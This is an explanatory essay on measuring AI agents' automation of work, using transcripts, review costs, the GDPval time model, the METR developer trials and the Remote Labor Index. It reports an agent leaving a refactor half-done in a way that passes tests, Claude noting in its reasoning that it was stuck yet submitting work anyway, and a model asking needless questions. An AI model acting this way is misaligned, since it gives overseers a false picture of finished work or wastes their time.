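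In one of the checks, the grading software runs the new tests that the agent wrote on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes on both the faulty and the repaired code hasn't detected the fault. This check would expose a useless test of the shop's discount, but it might miss one based on a misunderstanding of the rule.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, it repeatedly used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Both methods currently send text to the same place, so the user sees the whole warning and a test of the output would pass. If a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

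## What do people still do when they work with agents?

A programmer who read Claude's half-finished warning function would probably notice that some lines still used the old method. She could tell the agent to fix them, or change them herself in a minute. Both are interventions, but only the first would appear in the agent's transcript, so anyone who estimates automation from transcripts would miss the second.

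### Interventions and their traces

People intervene in four main ways.

| What the person does | Example in the bicycle shop | What appears in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the request | The owner explains that she meant one discount per order, not one per customer | Her message |
| Redirects the agent midway | She stops it when it starts to rewrite the whole payment page | The interruption, and usually her reason |
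| Edits the output | She rewrites two sentences of its email to customers | Nothing, if she does it in another program |
| Approves the output | She decides to put the repair live | A click if the agent asked for permission, otherwise nothing |

Edits to software are easier to trace than edits to emails, because programmers usually save every version of their code and few people keep such a record of their emails. A researcher could compare the agent's change to the code with the one that went live.

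The hardest intervention to detect is reading a result and finding nothing wrong. The owner may spend an hour doing this and would have stopped a bad repair, but neither the transcript nor the finished work shows that she looked.

### One report, three rates

Suppose the owner asks an agent for a 1,000-word report on whether last summer's discount code paid for itself. Writing it herself would take five hours. Within minutes, the agent produces a draft that puts the code's added profit at $4,000 and recommends running it again. She spends two hours comparing the draft with her accounts and remembers that a cycling club returned a large order in June. The agent had counted that order as a sale. Without it, the code lost $500. She changes 40 words, including the recommendation.

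The automation rate is 96% if we measure it by words kept, because 960 of the agent's 1,000 words survive. It is 60% if we measure it by time saved, because she still spent two of the five hours that the report would have taken her without the agent. It is zero if we measure it by who made the decisive correction, because the report was meant to answer one question and the agent's answer was wrong until she changed it.

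The transcript contains one request and one reply, so it looks like a job that the agent did alone.

Only the decisive correction shows whether the owner could have left the work to the agent. Judging the agent on one report is harsh. If she commissioned 100 reports and had to reverse the conclusions of ten, the agent would get 90% right by this count. But she would still have to check all 100, unless she had some other way to tell which ten were wrong.

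### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types. Anthropic counts two of them as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little discussion. In a feedback loop, the user asks for a result and then sends it back with comments. The other three types count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user works on something with Claude over several rounds. In learning, the user asks Claude to explain something, and in validation, the user asks Claude to assess the user's own work.

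Little separates a feedback loop from task iteration. In the index's June 2026 edition, Anthropic defines automation as completing a task with little or no input from the user, and gives the example of someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The second message is an intervention, but the conversation still counts as automated.

The first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, published in February 2025, classed 43% of conversations in Claude's chat product as automated. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) puts the share at 41% for January 2025 and shows how it has changed since.

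| Month of the data | Automated | Augmented | Directive conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | about 49% | about 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation, making up just under half of conversations. Three months later it had fallen back. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. Claude presumably didn't become less capable in those three months, so automation's share mostly reflects how people choose to use it. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

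The automated share is much higher among businesses that use Claude through its programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests without a chat window. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of these business uses as automated. A high share is expected, because when a program sends Claude thousands of invoices, there is no back-and-forth about each reply.

Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) reports that automation in this API traffic had then fallen sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also grown to a large share of the traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks. The later figures may therefore describe a different mix of work from the earlier ones.

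### After the conversation ends

The product a person uses also affects how much of their involvement Anthropic can see. In the June 2026 edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar. Claude Code users may have delegated more of the writing, or they may have edited it themselves. When an agent saves a file on the user's computer, the user can easily edit it there without sending another message.

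Much of the checking happens after the last message, so the transcript doesn't show it. The shop owner's report would count as automated even though she reversed its conclusion. A company whose software uses Claude to draft replies to customers may have an employee read every draft before it goes out. Anthropic acknowledges that people may review the work of API agents that seem autonomous, and that it can't observe this review.

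A high automated share could therefore hide a lot of human work. It could also include output that nobody read or used.

People may also stay heavily involved when Claude is doing well. *Learning curves* compares people who signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The more experienced users were more likely to work over several rounds and much less likely to hand over a task outright, yet Claude judged their conversations successful about five percentage points more often. The gap was three to four points after Anthropic accounted for differences such as the task. Some people who got poor results probably stopped using Claude within six months, which would make the remaining group look better. Still, Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might automate more, and it found the opposite.

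### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what people contributed in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done. Execution decisions were about details such as which files to change and what code to write.

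On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the terms of the shop's repair, they kept most of the specification and handed over most of the execution. They may have kept even more of the initiation, because someone who opens a session has usually already decided that the work is worth doing, and that decision may not appear in the transcript.

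These two figures don't give a single automation rate, because any overall share would depend on how finely the model that read the transcripts divided the work into decisions. The automated fraction of Epoch AI's list similarly depends on how Epoch AI split the tasks.

Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge had one in 28% to 33%. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

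Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject, so the difference isn't simply that experts bring easier tasks. But the model rated a user's expertise partly by what the user asked Claude to verify, and it counted passing tests as evidence of success, so someone who tells Claude to run the tests may score higher on both. The results exclude sessions that ran without a person present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

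### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user), and more experienced people in about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and part of the rise may follow directly from checking less beforehand, because a user who has already refused a bad action doesn't need to interrupt it. For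 the other 91% of experienced users' turns, the records don't show whether the user was watching.

People sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. When Claude sorted the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Counting every interruption as a failure of the agent would therefore be wrong fairly often.

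Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests for permission. Perfectly careful users would produce that rate if 93% of requests were harmless, but the average could also include users who click "yes" to nearly everything without reading. The programmer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe.

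People also check individual steps less often when the work is complicated. On the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Do agents ask when they need help?

People could safely supervise agents less if the agents stopped at the right moments. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

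Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. They adapted 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half software changes and half database queries, and put three to five gaps into each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Other tasks contain contradictory instructions.

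An agent usually discovers that information is missing only after it has started work. It can then question another language model, which plays a colleague. If the question is about some of the missing information, the simulated colleague supplies it, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues measured how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

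| Model | Queries, all information given | Queries, agent has to ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do most of the tasks but rarely asked for everything they needed. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places.) An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, which makes the fall in scores look worse. If the gaps were independent, an agent that asked about each of four gaps 80% of the time would resolve all four in 41% of attempts. The models did much worse than 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the queries and 35% in the software tasks.

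The GPT models usually didn't notice that anything was missing and carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway.

Training can change these habits. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding its questions. It gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database queries also improved its questions on software, and training only on software improved its questions on database queries.

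All four models in the table have successors, and newer models don't necessarily make the same mistake. In Microsoft's simulated company, GPT-6.1 Sol made the opposite mistake, stopping to ask when it already had enough information.

Trinh and colleagues also argue that people will always have to stay involved, because some knowledge exists only in their heads. Their benchmark can't test this claim, because they designed it so that only the simulated colleague could supply the answers. In a real office, an agent might find some of those answers in old messages.

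An agent that guesses can also look more autonomous than one that asks. If the agent in the bicycle shop had asked whether to count returned orders, the owner's answer would have added another intervention to the transcript. The agent guessed instead, which made the transcript shorter but the report wrong.

### Why checking can get worse

Even an agent that asks good questions relies on a person who can answer them and recognise a bad result. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can weaken these abilities. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

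Taking over an automated plant is hard for someone who has only been watching it. Skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Operators tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary operation.

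Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

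If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions. Bainbridge calls judging them "an impossible task".

Reviewing a report differs from watching a control panel because the shop's owner can read at her own pace, and a mistake won't cause an explosion within seconds. The findings on attention probably apply better to someone who watches an agent work for hours or answers a long series of permission requests. Bainbridge's argument about skill applies more widely, because a person who stops writing reports or code may slowly lose the knowledge needed to judge them.

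A better agent could leave more errors in the finished work. Suppose 10% of an agent's reports contain a serious error and the owner catches 90% of these, so she misses one bad report per 100 reports. A new model then makes serious errors in only 2% of its reports. Because she rarely finds an error, she reads less carefully and catches only 40% of the bad reports. She now misses 1.2 per 100 reports, although the agent produces a fifth as many bad ones.

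Some recent evidence suggests that these conditions exist in offices. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so many presumably don't read it all. The share of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic spent setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia warns that after an AI system has worked reliably for months, employees get used to checks that rarely change the result, yet still have to answer for its mistakes.

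The evidence on whether people lose skills is weaker. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in 2025, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the study raised concerns about losing skills. In a later survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people who delegated more were about as likely as others to report that they learned more with AI. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and that people's skills can erode even while they feel they are learning.

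None of these studies measured whether reviewers miss more errors over time. A company could find out by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording how many its staff catch in the first week and again after six months. It would have to do this sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A law firm has tried something similar, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary (2026) of Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a report based on interviews at 58 companies. When AI began to write the first drafts of some documents, the firm's junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting, so the firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. The juniors get practice finding mistakes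 with someone who can tell them what they missed, but they still draft less themselves than the seniors did at the same age.

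## When does checking and fixing AI output save time?

Correcting an AI's drafts can be useful practice for junior lawyers even if they could write the documents faster themselves. But people usually give work to an AI to save time, and they have to spend time checking the result even when it is good.

### Try, review and redo

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop wants to compare all her suppliers' prices, which would take her 400 minutes by hand. An agent produces a comparison in 5 minutes, and she spends 100 minutes reviewing it. She uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise throws it away and does the whole job herself.

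Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated how much time this procedure could save professionals. Let *M* be the model's time, *R* the time a person takes to review the result, *H* the time the person would need for the whole job, and *w* the chance that the result is acceptable. Then

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

If half of the agent's comparisons are acceptable, the owner needs 5 + 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 305 minutes on average, so she works 1.3 times as fast as she would alone. If only one in five is acceptable, she needs 425 minutes on average, which is slower than working alone. The agent saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*, which is about 0.26 here.

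This threshold depends mostly on how long checking takes compared with doing the job. If a program could check the comparison in 5 minutes, the agent would save time even if it succeeded in only 3% of attempts. If a proper review took 350 minutes, the agent would have to succeed in about 89% of attempts.

The formula counts the model's time the same as the person's, which matters little when the model takes 5 minutes. If an agent runs for ten hours overnight, the owner has lost time according to the formula, although only the review and any rework take up her working day.

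### What GDPval measured

GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quotation for a possible client.

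For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from models and people, and either chose the better piece or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because Claude, for instance, often wrote in the first person.

On these tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. Patwardhan and colleagues set *w* to the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the professional's, then calculated the speedup.

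| Model | Rated better than the professional's | Speed-up if nobody checks the result | Speed-up with one try, then redo by hand | Speed-up if the person keeps retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times as fast as professionals did, but after counting the time to review them and redo the bad ones, the work was only 1.12 times as fast as professionals working alone. With GPT-4o, professionals would have finished sooner on their own.

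In the last column, the person discards each bad result and asks again, which takes (*M* + *R*) / *w* on average if every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this estimate is too pessimistic because people improve their instructions after a failure. But it could be too optimistic, because a model often repeats a misunderstanding, and then each retry only adds another review.

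Averaging over tasks also underestimates the time needed, because models did worse on longer tasks. Suppose half of the owner's jobs take 100 minutes and the agent succeeds at 70% of them, while the other half take 700 minutes and it succeeds at 30%. The averages are still 400 minutes and 50%, so the formula gives 305 minutes. The true average is 365 minutes, because most of the failures are on the long jobs.

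Requiring a model to beat a professional is a strict standard. When other professionals rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they most often called them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people redid only the bad and catastrophic work, they would redo at most about 18% of GPT-5's work, and the speed-up would be at least 2.2x.

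The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests contain everything the model needs, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. The shop's owner would have to explain which suppliers she means and whether delivery charges count.

### Scores since the launch

When OpenAI published GDPval, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose deliverables won or tied 47.6% of the time. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, at 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

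If *w* were 84.9% and the other times stayed the same, people would work about 2.3 times as fast. Even with a perfect model, they would work only 3.6 times as fast, because they would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, runs its own version of GDPval, on which Astra scored about 45 points lower than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons with Astra's. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may have done less work on each deliverable.

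Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on GDPval wouldn't imply that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are self-contained and leave out the back-and-forth of ordinary work. They expect workers to spend a larger share of their time planning, delegating and checking.

### Repairs and missed errors

People often repair a bad draft instead of starting again. If the owner can fix a failed comparison in 60 minutes, her average time falls from 305 minutes to 135. She would save time even if every comparison needed fixing, because the total would be 165 minutes: 5 for the agent, 100 for the review and 60 for the repair. An agent can therefore be very useful even if it never produces an acceptable result by itself.

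Checking and fixing a draft works well when the error is a wrong price or a missing supplier. It works badly when the agent misunderstood the request, because the user may spend an hour trying to fix the draft before giving up and doing the job from the beginning.

Missed errors make the agent look faster. Suppose half of the comparisons are bad and the owner fails to notice a fifth of the bad ones. She then redoes 40% of the jobs instead of 50%, and her average time falls from 305 minutes to 265, but she trusts a bad comparison in one job out of ten.

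Let *L* be the minutes she loses by using a bad comparison. Each job then takes an average of 265 + 0.1*L* minutes of her time, and the agent saves her nothing if *L* is more than 1,350 minutes, or about 22 hours. She could easily lose that much time if a bad comparison leads her to sign a year's contract with the wrong supplier. Any study that measures time only until a person accepts the work will leave out this loss.

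### Developers who were slower with AI

Field studies can show whether people save time in practice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers working on large, established software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

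Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took another 4%. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. This fits the formula. A person who knows a program well can often make a change quickly, so *H* is low, but they still have to read and understand the AI's version.

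The programmers were free not to use AI when they expected it to be unhelpful, so they could have avoided most of the slowdown if they had known about it. But they were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. A person needs a fairly accurate idea of how often AI succeeds and how long everything takes to compare *w* with the threshold.

The models in the first trial are now old, and Becker and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to newer projects or less familiar code. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). New participants took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

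METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. The true saving was therefore probably larger than the estimates.

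Some of this may also have affected the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

Timing the work has also become harder, because people switch to another task while an agent runs. METR (2026) has since asked people how much AI speeds them up, but it calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence because people struggle to answer accurately.

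### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to code review at a software company where AI came to write most of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before they merge it into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

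The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46.

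The estimated gain from AI was 44% in the company's newer code but only 12% in its older code, and the 12% could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older code is consistent with METR's first trial, in which the projects were ten years old on average.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped largely by using AI to review the code as well.

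| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew much faster than their share of the total. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests received no review by a person. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 received no such review.

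Changes labelled as written by AI weren't less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month. People seem to have reviewed less because there was more to review, not because they trusted AI's code more. The labelled changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision, even after He and colleagues accounted for their size.

Less review didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and people were now reading less of the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

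*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, cites less reassuring figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that analyses software development. The developers' individual gains from AI persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros sells its analysis to software companies, and its figures don't establish that AI caused these increases.

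People also review less in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with traces of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain why it is low.

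### Why better models discourage review

As *w* rises, people who review everything spend more of their remaining time finding nothing wrong. It then becomes tempting to skip the review. Without one, the expected cost of a job is *M* + (1 − *w*)*L*, where *L* is again the cost of using a bad result. If a review catches every bad result, it is worth doing only when

*L* > *H* + *R* / (1 − *w*)

The table uses the owner's times from the beginning, with 400 minutes for the whole job and 100 for a review.

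| Chance that the result is acceptable | Average time with review | Share of that time spent reviewing | Review is worthwhile if a bad result costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 305 minutes | 33% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 185 minutes | 54% | 15 hours |
| 95% | 125 minutes | 80% | 40 hours |
| 99% | 109 minutes | 92% | 173 hours |

If the owner loses about ten hours to most bad results, she is right to stop reviewing results well before the agent reaches 95%. Real reviews also miss errors, so the true thresholds are higher.

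A few failures may do far more harm than the rest. Professionals rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their time estimates don't account for the harm from such mistakes.

Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time, an ordinary failure loses the owner 10 hours, and the 3% of failures that are catastrophic each lose her 5,000 hours. She then loses about 160 hours per failure on average, four times the threshold in the table, so she should keep reviewing. But if she stopped, she would probably conclude from experience that reviewing wasn't worthwhile. Over 100 jobs, she has an 86% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the five or so ordinary failures she could expect would take much less of her time than 100 reviews.

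In a company, the person who skips a review may not be the one who has to fix the mistake. For example, a developer saves an hour by approving a change without reading it, but a colleague may have to find the fault a year later.

People could instead decide what to review by how much damage a mistake could do. The shop's owner might stop checking routine price comparisons but still check any she will base a contract on, even if the agent is equally accurate on both. This requires knowing in advance which mistakes would do serious damage. That is harder with software, where a small change to the discount rule can stop customers from paying.

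## What do automation rates from tests of whole jobs measure?

To decide how carefully to check an agent's work, the owner of the bicycle shop needs to know roughly how often it is good enough. She could keep her own records, but a newer model might replace the agent before she has enough. Researchers have tried to measure this rate more generally by giving agents whole professional jobs to do and counting how many of the results people would accept.

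### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety's freelance test, the Remote Labor Index, has 240 projects, which the center and Scale AI collected mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project includes the input files, the deliverable that a professional produced, and a brief describing the work.

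In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. The agent receives a photograph and a table of measurements, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours.

Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and give one of three grades. The lowest grade means a reasonable client would reject the agent's work. The middle grade means the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does. The highest means it is better than the professional's work. Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the top two grades.

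Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists before settling on this method, but found that a deliverable could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agree on which projects are good, because almost all of the early work was bad. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

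The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers left out work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and teamwork, such as project management. They also left out physical work and anything whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. They excluded back-end development, the programming behind a website, because it was too hard to evaluate in a web browser.

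These exclusions could push the rate in either direction. Agents might do badly at managing a team, but programming is among the things they do best. Brand and Burnham point out that the test is skewed towards multimedia because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result. We therefore can't read the automation rate as the share of all remote work that AI can do.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

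When the researchers released the test in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The numbers of projects in this table are derived from the published rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Its own scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | The researchers' scaffold, after upgrades |
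| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex CLI with a critic, $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic, $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with a critic, $150 per project |

The first published figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could grade only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% means they had accepted 35 of the 218. If Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Based on the later figure, it probably succeeded on about three of them.

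Fable 5 also leads Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, which has no results for GPT-6 Astra or later versions of Fable.

Some of the improvement since October comes from better scaffolds and bigger budgets. According to Brand and Burnham, the researchers' own scaffolds originally gave models one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The spending limit was $30. The Center for AI Safety's current set-up allows 24 hours and includes professional software and a critic.

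The scaffold may matter a lot even for the same model. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it also had to operate a desktop. The difference is only two projects and could be chance, but it is large relative to the agents' scores, since none in the first round completed more than six.

The researchers changed the models and the set-up together, so it is hard to tell how much of the sixfold rise came from the models. They could find out by running an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, in the current set-up. The fairest comparison in the table is between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same kind of scaffold. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but mainly because Anthropic charges more for each piece of text the model processes. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

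The larger budget matters to a client, though. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would cost the client about $950, because the client also pays for the failures. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure would be $600. The true costs are lower, because the center set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. But a client with a typical $200 project might not save money by trying the agent first.

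The rate also depends on whether expensive projects count for more than cheap ones. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were mostly cheap and made up 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

### The people around each project

An agent in this test only carries out the work and does some of the checking. A client had already decided the work was worth paying for, and a person had written the brief.

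The brief probably also contains more than a client would have thought to include at the start. The freelancer supplied it after doing the job, and so knew what information the project required. The researchers asked for more if anything was missing. The shop owner, ordering her first advertisement, might forget to mention where she plans to show it.

Human evaluators also judged the agent's work, and they could compare it with a finished professional version of the same project. They took 11.4 minutes on average to review work that takes a professional days. If the shop's owner could review work that quickly, trying an agent first would save her time even if it usually failed. But she wouldn't have a professional version to compare it with, because if she had one she wouldn't need the agent.

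Early agents were also easier to evaluate quickly because their failures were often obvious. In about 400 evaluations from the first round, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Fable 5's engagement ring looks much better, and an evaluator has to examine how the metal holds the stone to see that it isn't professional work. As agents improve, evaluators may need more time to find flaws, or may start to miss them.

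The test is harsher than ordinary freelance work in one respect, because the agent gets no feedback from the client, while a human freelancer can send a draft and revise it after a few comments. Some of the rejected projects might have needed only one round of comments to be accepted. But each comment would be an intervention, so a project that needed them wouldn't be fully automated.

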